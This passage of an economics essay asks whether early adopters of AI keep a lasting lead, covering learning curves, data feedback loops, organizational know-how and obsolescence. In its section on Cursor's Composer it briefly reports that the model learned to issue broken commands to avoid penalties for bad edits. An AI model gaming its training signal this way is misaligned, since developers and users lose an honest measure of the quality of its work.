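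Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip, the EPROM. He too found that firms learned most from their own experience, and about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. But he reached a different conclusion about learning from one generation to the next, which was pervasive in EPROMs. A lead in experience can apparently survive a change of generation in one product but not in a closely related one.

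The industry has changed a great deal since these studies. The slides *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* describe Irwin and Klenow's paper as the last rigorous evidence on learning by doing in chips. In newer work, Goldberg and Juhász again find learning within firms and substantial spillovers across borders, and they find that a firm's experience with one product helps it make others. Much of the knowledge seems to spread through suppliers and through companies that design chips but pay others to make them. Firms can limit these spillovers by keeping their best technology out of certain countries. The spillover rate of 0.3 from the 1980s is therefore a poor guide to how much two rival countries would learn from each other today.

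### Barriers to entry and national specialization

*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models how firms compete when their costs fall with experience. In such a model, each sale is partly an investment. If a unit costs $100 to make but the experience will save $15 on later units, a firm gains by selling it for $90. An early firm can use low prices to win a large market share, and its costs may have fallen a long way by the time a competitor arrives. The newcomer can also sell at a loss, but it has fewer future sales from which to recover that loss.

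Production experience keeps newcomers out only if most of the learning stays inside the firm and continues for long enough. If the learning spreads, newcomers benefit from it too. If costs reach their floor within a few months, newcomers soon catch up, and if costs fall extremely slowly, the early firm has little advantage. The barrier is therefore likely to be strongest when learning happens at a moderate speed. Even then, the early firm may make little profit, because rivals competing for experience can drive prices down.

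Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, moved the argument from firms to countries. His model has two countries and many industries. Producers learn from the experience of everyone in their industry at home but, in the simplest version, not from producers abroad. Each good is made wherever it is cheaper, given wages and productivity. The country that makes a good gets better at making it while the other learns nothing, so the productivity gap widens and the original division of industries becomes locked in, even if it began by accident.

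Deliberate policy can overcome this kind of lock-in. A government can subsidize an industry in which its country is only slightly uncompetitive, stop once local producers have enough experience, and move on to the next one. This is the "narrow moving band" in Krugman's title.

The model depends on producers learning more from their compatriots than from foreigners. For every type of chip they studied, Irwin and Klenow rejected the hypothesis that knowledge spread fully within a country but not abroad. Spillovers within a country were generally no stronger than spillovers across borders, so they had little reason to expect lock-in from this channel.

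Partial spillovers would still allow a lead but would limit its size. Suppose one country makes all of a product, the other makes none, and each foreign unit adds 0.3 times as much experience as a domestic one. The second country then always has 30% of the first one's experience. On a 20% learning curve, its costs would be 47% higher, however much the first country produced. It could still compete if its wages were about a third lower.

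Krugman's gap also stops growing if the leading country's producers have nothing more to learn and their productivity levels off. The lead persists because the other country still has no experience. But the lead is easier to overturn than if learning continued, since a subsidy only has to last until the other country's producers reach the same level of productivity.

### Experience with AI

An aircraft maker can measure its experience by counting the planes it has built, but it is less obvious whether a user of AI should count prompts, finished tasks, months of use or something else. Arrow thought that repeating the same problem soon teaches very little, so he measured experience by cumulative investment, because each new machine brings new problems. By the same reasoning, an insurer that has run a million similar windscreen claims through its AI model may have learned less than one that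 has tried the model on fifty kinds of claim, although the million claims also produce data, which can be valuable in a different way. The number of new uses a firm has put into working order might be the best equivalent of cumulative output, but it is hard to observe from outside.

The available evidence uses time since sign-up as a measure of users' experience. *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report by Anthropic (2026), analysed conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than other users to have a successful conversation.

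Their conversations with Claude were also more often about work, by 7 percentage points, and they were more inclined to go back and forth with the model than to hand over a task completely. They might have succeeded more often only because they brought it more suitable tasks. When Anthropic compared people within the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a particular company, the difference in success rates fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model used, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

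These comparisons account for differences in the tasks people choose but not in the people themselves. In a sample from a single week, everyone with a year's experience signed up a year earlier, when users may have been more technical. They might have been just as successful on their first day. People who signed up then and gave up in frustration are missing from the sample, which makes the remaining early users look better. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and could reduce them by following the same people over time and comparing their early and later conversations on similar tasks. Ideally, those conversations would use the same model, because otherwise an improvement in Claude would look like an improvement in its users.

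The measure of success is also weak because Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Someone who writes clear instructions and keeps correcting the answer may produce a transcript that looks successful even if the result wasn't useful at work.

Even if all 4 points came from learning, the gain would be modest, at the lower end of what Jovanovic describes for individuals. The largest gains he describes came from groups, and Anthropic's figures cover individual conversations, so a team that has reorganized its work around AI could have learned much more. As with the two factories, the relative gap in experience shrinks over time. If two colleagues use AI equally but one started a year earlier, the early starter has twice as much experience when the other has used it for one year, but only 1.2 times as much when the other has used it for five.

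Claude use is becoming more even across US states but slightly more concentrated among countries. At the recent pace, states with low use would roughly match the others in use per person in five to nine years. Among countries, the top 20 accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in Anthropic's previous report. These figures cover only one AI product over a short period. Still, a country with more than an early start, one that continues to use AI more than others, keeps adding to its lead in experience.

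## Data generated by use

Handling a million similar windscreen claims may teach an insurer's staff very little, but it leaves the insurer with records of damage, repairs and costs for every claim. With those records, the insurer can predict the cost of the next claim more accurately and quote better prices, and so win more customers and collect more records. In this data feedback loop, use generates data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use.

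The loop resembles learning by doing, except that a rival can buy or copy a data set, while the people and routines that learning by doing improves are hard to buy separately from the firm. The loop also differs from a network effect, in which people value a product because others use it, as with telephones. An insurer's customers, for example, gain from each other only if the insurer does something useful with their records.

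This loop gives a lasting lead only if extra data keeps improving the product, rivals cannot get equivalent data, and old data stays relevant.

### Data as an asset that loses value

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, treat data as an asset that helps firms predict. Each firm in their model must choose a production method without knowing the best one, which drifts over time. Every sale gives the firm another imprecise clue about the best method. Firms with more clues make better goods, so it pays them to produce more, which generates more clues.

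This gives increasing returns at first. A firm with little data makes poor goods, sells few and so collects little data. It may have to buy data or sell at a loss for a while, as Amazon did when it lost $2.8 billion in its early years. A firm that enters alone, after its rivals have built up their data, also grows more slowly than firms that all start together, because the rivals' good products keep prices low. So far, early adopters have the advantage in the model.

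The returns from more data later diminish, because a forecast error cannot fall below zero and some of it is due to chance. Suppose an insurer predicts its monthly bill for water damage. With 100 past claims, its estimate of the underlying average is typically off by 10%, and this error falls with the square root of the number of claims. The weather moves the bill by about another 5%, which no amount of past data can predict.

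| Past claims | Error in the estimate | Improvement on the row above | Total error, with weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | | 11.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 6.8 points | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.2 points | 5.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.7 points | 5.0% |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the error in the estimate by about two thirds, so the absolute improvement shrinks as the data grows. An insurer with 100,000 claims predicts its bill less than 0.1 points better than a rival with 10,000.

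Data also loses value as the world changes. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, by the precision of its forecasts, which is one divided by the expected squared error. If the firm learns nothing new for a period, the share of the stock that it loses is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho^2 + \sigma^2\,\Omega}$$

ρ is how far the thing being predicted carries over from one period to the next, and σ² is the size of the random changes to it. If ρ is 1 and σ² is 0.1, a firm with a stock of 10 loses half of it in one period, while a firm with a stock of 100 loses 91%. That leaves them with 5 and 9.1, so a tenfold lead shrinks to less than twofold. Even a firm that knew the exact value last period does not know how much it has changed since. The two insurers in the earlier example each lost 20% of their know-how a year, but with data the leader loses a larger share than the follower,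 so the gap closes faster.

How fast data loses value depends on what the firm is predicting. Farboodi and Veldkamp contrast consumers' tastes, which are fairly stable, with more changeable stock market orders. Accountants write off all data over three years, as they do software, regardless of this difference.

The total value could still be large. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that American GDP would have been 3–6% higher in each year from 2003 to 2018 if statisticians had counted the data that customers hand over with their purchases. They infer that data accumulated from firms' increasingly accurate sales forecasts, but better methods could also have improved those forecasts.

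In the basic model, data alone cannot keep an economy growing. The exception is data that firms use for research, because an improved design stays improved after the records behind it go out of date. This may matter a good deal for companies that use records from today's AI to build the next model.

### One customer or many

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models firms that compete by learning from customers' data. This learning makes the product more valuable to customers, rather than cheaper to produce, as an aircraft maker's experience does. It can also adapt the product to an individual customer while that customer is still using it.

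In the published version of the model, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish between within-user and across-user learning. *Is knowledge power?*, their article for the economics consultancy Oxera, gives examples of both. A Nest thermostat adapts to the household that uses it, while a self-driving system gets more accurate as its makers collect more driving data.

Learning from an individual user's data can help an established firm keep that customer. A household that has used its thermostat for two years would have to start again with another brand, so the maker can probably keep its business. But that data gives the maker no advantage in competing for a household that has never owned one. Learning across users also helps the firm win new customers, as long as extra data still makes a noticeable difference. Once a rival has enough data that more would barely improve its product, the established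 firm's larger stock is worth little.

Rivals may not need data from their own customers. Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) reports that better AI and public data sets largely removed the value of unique customer data in speech recognition. Hagiu, quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, says the belief that customer data creates an unbeatable cycle "is usually wrong".

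### Evidence from sales forecasts and search engines

Bajari and colleagues tested the value of extra data on Amazon's weekly sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019). Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history got longer, but the gains shrank. Having more products to learn from made almost no difference in most categories. A retailer that has sold kettles for five years can therefore predict kettle sales better than a newcomer, but it gains little from having sold toasters as well. Amazon's forecasts also improved over time even with the same amount of data, which suggests its methods were getting better.

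Search engines learn from which results people click. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and reduced the click data available to it in steps. People rated results for 493 queries, including results produced with as little as 1% of the click data, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

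For popular queries, the quality of results stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data and was similar to Google's. For rare queries, it was still improving when all the data was used and remained well below Google's. Rare queries made up 74% of searches, so Cliqz had too little data for most searches despite having plenty overall. Additional data about any one query can evidently become less useful while a company still has too little data about most queries. The experiment doesn't show whether more data would have closed the gap with Google, because the two companies' algorithms also differed.

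A larger search engine seems to gain less from additional data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing. Each doubling of searches for a term raised the share of users who clicked the top result by roughly half a percentage point. On that basis, access to Google's data would raise that share across Bing from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, partly because new search terms may not be typical.

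They also examined the other half of the loop, whether a better product attracts more users. They paid some Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for a random part of this group. The people who saw reversed results rated Bing lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a simulation, giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share of American desktop searches unchanged at 88.9%. Removing users' inertia and their misconceptions about Bing raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Google's lead therefore seems to come largely from people preferring Google, partly from habit and reputation, and only a little from current feedback from click data.

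Rivals can sometimes get access to data they lack. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen at a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's data through a software connection. When the researchers removed the connection for some users, clicks on search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The connection helped the smaller search engine, but the market leader could presumably have ended it.

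### What general AI models changed

In all these cases, a firm could not have a good prediction system without relevant data. A general AI model is already trained on a huge amount of public text, so a firm's own data has to add something to that.

Bloomberg, the financial information company, tried to build a better language model from financial documents it had collected over decades. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 363 billion tokens (short pieces of text) about finance and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model clearly outperformed earlier general models of similar size on most financial tasks.

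Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial text | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying news headlines | 82 | 86 |
| Answering questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

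Even BloombergGPT's one win probably owes little to the financial data, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model, also scored 61 on that task.

BloombergGPT is weaker evidence against the value of proprietary data than it first appears. Most of its financial text came from web pages, and Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better because it was larger. They also used public tests, which don't cover the internal tasks Bloomberg built the model for. The comparison does show that a large collection of text about an industry gave little protection against a much better general model.

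Labelled examples of the exact task kept their value better. In the same comparison, a small model trained on headlines that people had already classified scored 95, while GPT-4 scored 86. At identifying how companies and people in financial filings were connected, another small model scored 56 and GPT-4 scored 47. These 2023 results suggest that a firm's records of correct decisions may be worth more than its archive of documents, though current models would presumably do better.

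### Records of work

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has more recently used records of this kind to train its own model, Composer. When the model suggests an edit, the programmer may keep it, undo it or complain, and Cursor turns these reactions into training signals. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* summarizes the company's results for Composer 1.5. Cursor could release a new version every five hours, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Training on these signals also taught the model to issue broken commands to avoid being penalized for bad edits, and Cursor's staff had to correct this.

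Those are modest gains, although a company can repeat the process many times. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi 2.5, a model that anyone can download. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the company then trained the model further on code and on simulated tasks with the same tools that Composer uses in practice. The result rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. This shows that specialized training can add a lot to a general model. However, Cursor has not disclosed all the data it used, and simulated tasks may have contributed more than customers' reactions.

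In theory, such a loop could let one AI developer take the whole market. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a developer's stock of useful data, D, as

$$\dot{D} = \eta\,Q - \mu\,D$$

where Q is the amount of use, η is how much useful data each unit of use provides, and μ is the rate at which data goes out of date. If the loop is strong enough, a small lead in use grows until one developer dominates. If it is weaker, several developers continue to compete. Cursor's figures cannot settle which case applies, because they don't compare it with its rivals.

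When an AI supplier learns a lot from its customers' use, firms that adopted its product early may lose their lead sooner. If an early customer's corrections improve Cursor's Composer model for everyone, a competitor that signs up two years later gets the benefit on its first day. The early customer keeps more of the benefit if the supplier adapts the model for that customer alone, which Cursor says it is exploring, or if the customer keeps the records of its corrections for itself.

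A company can use such records to build an evaluation set, a collection of its own cases with known correct answers. Cursor has one drawn from real software engineering. An insurer could test each new AI model on 400 settled water-damage claims before letting it handle live ones. If a model gets 90% of them right, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, which is good enough for many decisions. A late rival could collect 400 common claims within weeks, but if one kind of claim occurs only 20 times a year, collecting 400 takes 20 years. As with search engines, a head start in data is most likely to last when the data covers rare cases.

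Even then, the advantage may belong to the older insurer rather than the earlier adopter of AI. A firm that has kept good files since 1990 has its rare claims on record whether or not it uses AI. It lacks a record of the mistakes AI models made on those claims and how its staff corrected them, but some of that record will lose its value when a newer model makes different mistakes.

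## Organizational know-how and how rivals acquire it

An insurer could sell a competitor its file of settled claims, but it would struggle to sell the way its claims office works. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, built a theory of lasting advantage on this difference. An asset that any firm can buy at the market price gives no firm a lasting advantage. Firms can't buy their dealers' loyalty or a reputation for quality, so they have to build these over years, and a rival has to build its own or find a substitute. By this reasoning, access to an AI model gives no lasting lead, but the organization capital that a firm builds around the model might.

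### Why know-how can be hard to copy

Dierickx and Cool describe several conditions that slow imitation, and they warn that many assets don't meet them. One such condition is that building an asset quickly costs more than building it slowly. In their example, a British lord tells an American visitor that a perfect lawn needs good soil, seed, and five centuries of watering and mowing. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first has a smaller version of this problem. It can't find out how well the system works during a flu season until there is one, and adding people to the project won't shorten the wait.

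Say that an insurer gains 10 units of know-how in a year when it spends $1 million on redesigning its work, and that it has to spend four times as much to learn twice as fast. If it loses nothing along the way, 40 units cost:

| Time taken | Spending per year | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $1m | $4m |
| 2 years | $4m | $8m |
| 1 year | $16m | $16m |

A rival in no hurry pays the same $4 million as the early insurer did. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* also assumes diminishing returns to effort in its formal model of competing firms. Diminishing returns make it expensive to catch up fast, but they don't stop a patient rival. They can even hurt the leader if know-how loses its value quickly, because the leader then has to keep replacing it at a high rate, which is expensive. Dierickx and Cool think a lead is extremely hard to sustain in that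 case.

A firm may also find it easier to add to an asset it already has a lot of (premise 3). An insurer that has automated its windscreen claims can automate travel claims with less effort, because it already has test cases and staff who know how to check a model's work. Dierickx and Cool note that this effect can keep a leader ahead even when its know-how loses value fast.

Assets can also depend on each other. A hospital might buy an AI system that reads scans in a minute, but patients won't go home any sooner if the report waits overnight for a doctor's signature. To get the benefit, the hospital has to change how doctors sign off reports, when the discharge team works and how the pharmacy prepares medicines. A competitor that copies only the scan reader gets faster reports but doesn't discharge patients any sooner.

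Outsiders may be unable to tell which part of a firm's system makes it successful. An insurer might introduce a new model, shorter claim forms and smaller teams in the same year, and then settle claims twice as fast. A rival that buys the same model may gain little if most of the improvement came from the shorter forms and smaller teams.

The insurer's managers may not know which change worked either, so the success would be difficult to repeat in another office. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 35,000 American factories on practices such as tracking performance. They found that 40% of the variation in practices was between factories in the same firm. Some of those factories may have needed different practices, but secrecy can't explain the differences, so good practices seem to spread slowly even when nobody is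 trying to hide them.

Know-how that rivals can't copy isn't necessarily profitable. *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, a reply in the same journal issue, argues that an asset's returns must be compared with the cost of accumulating it. If the insurer's 40 units bring in only the $4 million they cost, the insurer is more productive than its rivals but has made no profit on its know-how.

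A rival may also find a way to do without the asset. Xerox had an extensive network of technicians to service its photocopiers, and a newcomer would have struggled to build one like it. Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, which made part of Xerox's network obsolete.

### Evidence from computers and management training

Studies of earlier technology support the idea that assets depend on each other. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) found that computers and a particular way of organizing work were complements, each making the other more valuable. Firms that worked this way gave line workers broader responsibilities and more decisions to make, and relied more on self-managing teams. The published version (Bresnahan et al., 2002) adds new products and services as a third complement. A rival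 that bought the computers without reorganizing would therefore have gained less. However, firms chose whether to reorganize, and those that did may have been better run in general.

Experiments avoid this problem. In one, consultants taught modern management practices to a randomly chosen group of Indian weaving plants, and productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?*. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the control plants. That is a loss of about 7% a year, far less than the 39% that Benkard estimated for Lockheed's production experience. The most common reasons firms gave for dropping practices included managers leaving and directors having too little time. Many practices had spread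 to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms.

Italian firms kept more of what they learned. In the 1950s, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American companies and learn how they operated, and it subsidized loans for American machines. After firms had applied, the American government unexpectedly cut the budget, and only applicants in five small areas took part. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compares these participants with the applicants excluded by the cut.

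Her article for Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*, reports that productivity at firms that sent managers rose by 15% within a year, relative to the comparison firms, and by 49% over 15 years. After 15 years, 90% of them were still in business, against 68% of the comparison firms. More than 90% adopted the American practices, including regular machine maintenance and order tracking, and were still using them at the end of the period.

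The lead widened by roughly 2% a year after the initial jump, only partly because of the practices themselves. Better performance also made it easier for firms to borrow money, which they invested in more plants and equipment. Giorcelli calculated productivity from revenue, so some of the gain may reflect higher prices, perhaps helped by the firms' new spending on branding and advertising.

Firms that received only machines also improved, but their gains levelled off after about ten years. UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer* suggests this happened because the machines wore out or broke down and nobody nearby knew how to repair them. Firms that received both machines and training gained more than the sum of the two separate effects.

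Almost nothing spread to other Italian firms. They may not have known what the trained managers were doing, or may have attributed the success to something else, such as useful contacts. The trained firms had no reason to explain their methods to competitors. Their managers rarely took the methods elsewhere, since 88% of those who had visited the United States were still at the same firm 15 years later.

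These results support both sides of the argument about AI. Good practices can last for many years and stay inside the firms that have them, as a lasting lead requires. But outsiders taught the Indian and Italian firms these practices in a short time, and in Italy the training helped most at larger firms that had initially been less productive.

Know-how can also cross borders this way. In the 1950s the Soviet Union sent China equipment for large industrial plants and trained the plants' engineers and supervisors. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li followed these plants for more than four decades and found that the transfer of know-how had permanent effects.

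In both the Italian and the Chinese case, a government taught its allies for political reasons. A country that is behind in AI can't count on the leader to do the same, and a firm certainly can't expect it of a competitor. Rivals have to get the know-how in other ways.

### Hiring, buying and renting know-how

The most direct way for rivals to acquire know-how is to hire people who have it. Wang, Feng and Sun studied this in *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), using about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI skills and identified about 1.2 million AI workers, around 0.2% of the total. They then traced these workers' moves between employers and linked the moves to the accounts of 3,502 listed companies.

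Wang and colleagues scored each company by the average share of employees working on AI at the firms it hired its AI staff from, weighted by how many came from each. If an insurer hires three quarters of its AI staff from a firm where 2% of employees work on AI, and the rest from a firm where 0.4% do, its score is 1.6%. They then tested whether companies with higher scores had higher sales, after accounting for their own labour, capital, materials and AI staff.

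They did, but the effect was small. The estimate implies that a company whose sources are twice as AI-intensive has about 0.35% higher sales from the same inputs. Wang and colleagues stress that AI workers are a tiny group and that, relative to their numbers, the effect is two to three times as large as for other IT workers. This is good evidence that each worker's move matters, but weaker evidence that a company that is behind can catch up through hiring alone.

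Wang and colleagues also report that the benefit comes mainly from hiring people who worked at "flat" firms, with few layers of management, or at firms that experiment a lot. When they included both traits together, only flatness still had a clear effect. But they measured flatness by dividing a firm's number of employees by its number of job levels, which can't exceed 12. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and 4 levels scores 15. Because this measure mostly reflects firm size, the result may mean that people learn useful things about AI at big companies, which is almost the opposite of what the paper concludes.

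Hiring may cause the higher sales, or successful companies may attract better recruits. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. The effect had the same direction in these tests, but they decline to interpret its size because the estimates became much larger.

AI staff who came from flat or experimenting firms received larger pay rises when they moved, so the companies that hired them paid for the knowledge, and part of its value went to the workers. Their old employers presumably got nothing. An early adopter could therefore pay for years of trial and error, and a competitor could then get some of the results for the cost of a few salaries. This was much less likely in 1950s Italy, where managers stayed with their companies.

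Consultants and software vendors can spread know-how without anyone changing jobs. A consultancy that has helped one insurer reorganize its claims work around AI will know which mistakes to avoid at the next one. Sometimes the early adopter becomes the vendor. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) describes NotCo, a food company that uses an AI system called Giuseppe to invent plant-based versions of animal products. One of Giuseppe's early milk recipes included dill, and the milk came out green. The recipe NotCo eventually sold contains pineapple and cabbage. By 2021, more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over a hundred recipes a month and feeding their judgments back into the system.

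In 2022 NotCo raised $70 million to offer Giuseppe to other food companies, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut. Customers can now pay to use a system built on years of tasting without employing the tasters. Chatterji and colleagues think companies will still need their own experts to work alongside such a system, and Barry Callebaut has a century of experience with chocolate. The partnership is too new to show how much of what Giuseppe learned from milk is useful for chocolate.

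Renting a general AI model is easier still, and it gives a latecomer the same model as the early adopter. Anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it to their own work, as Cursor did with Kimi 2.5, and the supplier can't later withdraw it. This also makes open-weight models useful to countries that have no leading AI company of their own. But none of these models comes with another firm's procedures. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) concludes that because the technology is so widely available, the advantage must lie in routines and tacit knowledge (what people know but can't easily put into words), which rivals find hard to imitate. The first half of that argument is sound, but the second assumes that AI leaves routines and tacit knowledge as hard to imitate as before.

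### AI as a way to copy know-how

AI may make know-how easier to copy. Traditional computer programs needed someone to write down the rules, which nobody can do for tacit knowledge. An AI model can instead learn from examples of good work and make what it has learned available to everyone who uses it.

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. An outside AI supplier had trained a model on records of support conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers. While an agent chatted with a customer, the model suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent was free to ignore.

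The company introduced the tool gradually because it had few trainers and a limited budget. This let the economists compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't, while allowing for each person's usual performance and time in the job. The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 36% for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats per hour, but the quality of their work fell slightly and the number of problems they solved per hour did not change significantly.

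After two months, new agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, a level that those without it took eight to ten months to reach. Managers decided who got the tool first, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a small pilot with randomly chosen agents gave similar overall results.

Agents retained some of what they learned from the tool. When it broke down, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the best ones. These results suggest that the model had learned some of what the best agents knew, and that their colleagues learned it from the tool.

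*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less impressive results from a newer experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer service agents. Agents with the assistant worked faster and received better ratings from customers, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents improved most, while the best agents' service got worse, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they juggled several chats at once. A smaller gap between workers therefore doesn't prove that the weaker ones have learned what the stronger ones know.

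Both studies covered workers within a single company, and gaps between workers can shrink without gaps between firms shrinking. Suppose the best staff at insurer A settle 3.0 claims an hour and the best at insurer B settle 2.4. In each firm, an AI tool moves novices halfway towards the staff whose work it was trained on.

| | Novices at A | Novices at B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 2.0 | 1.6 | 25% |
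| Each firm's tool learns from its own best staff | 2.5 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Both firms' tools learn from A's best staff | 2.5 | 2.3 | 9% |

Novices in both firms get better in every case, but B catches up only if it can use what A's staff know. As with Cursor's customers, this depends largely on whether a shared supplier uses one client's records to improve the product for others.

Even if A does not share its tool, departing staff will take some of its know-how with them. Industry estimates put turnover in American contact centres at about 60% a year. A tool that quickly teaches novices what only a few veterans used to know also increases the number of people who can take that knowledge to a competitor.

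### Know-how that stays inside

AI tools still lack much of what employees know about their company. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested twelve AI agents on questions about a company's records. The best agents could answer almost any question that required only calculation, but they did much worse when they had to work out which records the company relied on. For example, one question required them to notice that only one of several proposals had a price that was still valid on the day of signing. On that question and a similar one, the agents were right in one of 72 attempts. But when a field in the records named the system to trust, Claude Fable 5.1 found the right answer every time.

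This is weak evidence that know-how stays inside the firm, because the missing knowledge was only a handful of facts, the kind a new employee learns in the first few weeks. A competitor has no use for those facts, because its records work differently and its employees already understand them. Knowledge that rivals don't need gives little protection, even if it is impossible to copy. A latecomer would want more general knowledge from an early adopter, such as which decisions to leave to AI and how to check them, and staff and consultants can take that knowledge with them.

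Firms have begun to write down the specific knowledge as well. Leading companies in Japan are running pilots that use AI to pass on what experienced workers know, according to *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026). *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes a shared store of rules for AI agents that handle purchasing, from the first order to the final payment. If staff keep resolving the same mismatch the same way, that solution becomes a rule that every agent can use. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes a similar approach for software development, and *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using the process descriptions that many large companies already keep.

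These are mostly designs, and there is little evidence yet on how much they help. If they work, they should make know-how last longer, since a rule in a shared system stays when the employee who wrote it leaves. But a rule that an AI agent can read is also easy to copy, and an employee could take a file of instructions much more easily than a department's habits.

AI could also help a latecomer document its own work. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) starts from the activity log of a software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It divides the log into eight roles, works out the usual order of steps and the rules each role follows, and uses these to generate an AI agent for each role. Many open-source projects keep such logs in public, so an outsider could do the same with a project it admires. An insurer's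 logs are private, so competitors can't use them, but an insurer that starts late can still use its own.

That could save the latecomer months of interviews and flow charts, but it would not give the latecomer a better process. An agent that learns from a log of the old process will reproduce it, including the overnight wait for a signature, whereas the early adopter's gains came from changing the process.

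## Obsolescence and the case for starting late

An early adopter's know-how can lose its value even if nobody copies it. Premise 5 assumes that this happens slowly, but the speed depends on the cause. Servers wear out, and firms forget what they know when people leave, as Lockheed did. Obsolescence is the loss of value when something better or cheaper appears, even though the asset still works. A firm can limit wear and forgetting by maintaining its servers and writing down its procedures, but it can't prevent obsolescence this way because it doesn't control what other people invent.

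Suppose an insurer paid $2 million for an AI claims system, and a rival can now buy an equally good one for $500,000. The insurer settles claims as quickly as before, but its head start is now worth only the $500,000 the rival would have to pay to catch up.

Obsolescence can also happen all at once, as when telephone companies replaced entire copper networks with fibre optics. The early insurer in the stock example had a lead of 24.4 units when its rival started. If a new generation of AI had made 60% of existing know-how useless at that moment, the lead would have dropped to 9.8 units, because the rival had no know-how to lose yet.

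New technology can also make a firm's best people more valuable elsewhere. If a start-up with a better AI system could get more value from an insurer's claims manager, the insurer has to raise the manager's pay or lose the manager and their know-how. Either way, the insurer's owners earn less from that know-how.

### Half-lives

If an asset loses a constant share δ of its value each year, its half-life in years is

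$$T = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\delta)}$$

δ is hard to measure for know-how. Accounting rules keep the knowledge and organization capital that a firm creates internally off its balance sheet (Ewens, Peters and Wang, 2025, *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*), so researchers have to estimate it. A common method for organization capital adds up a firm's overhead spending, which includes training, consulting and information technology, and subtracts an assumed 15% of the stock each year.

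The traditional depreciation rate for research and development is also 15%, which is probably too low. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* uses American data from 1987 to 2008 to estimate rates for the main high-tech industries. The rates differ between industries and are generally above 15%.

The official depreciation rates for software are not based on studies of software either, because the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had none when it set them. It used its method for assets without data, which for equipment divides 1.65 by the expected life in years. A program expected to last five years therefore loses 33% of its value a year, and one expected to last three years loses 55%.

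Poleg calculated depreciation in 2024 as a share of the stock American businesses held at the end of that year. The half-lives for these broad categories are approximate because each category combines many kinds of assets.

| Asset | Yearly loss | Half-life |
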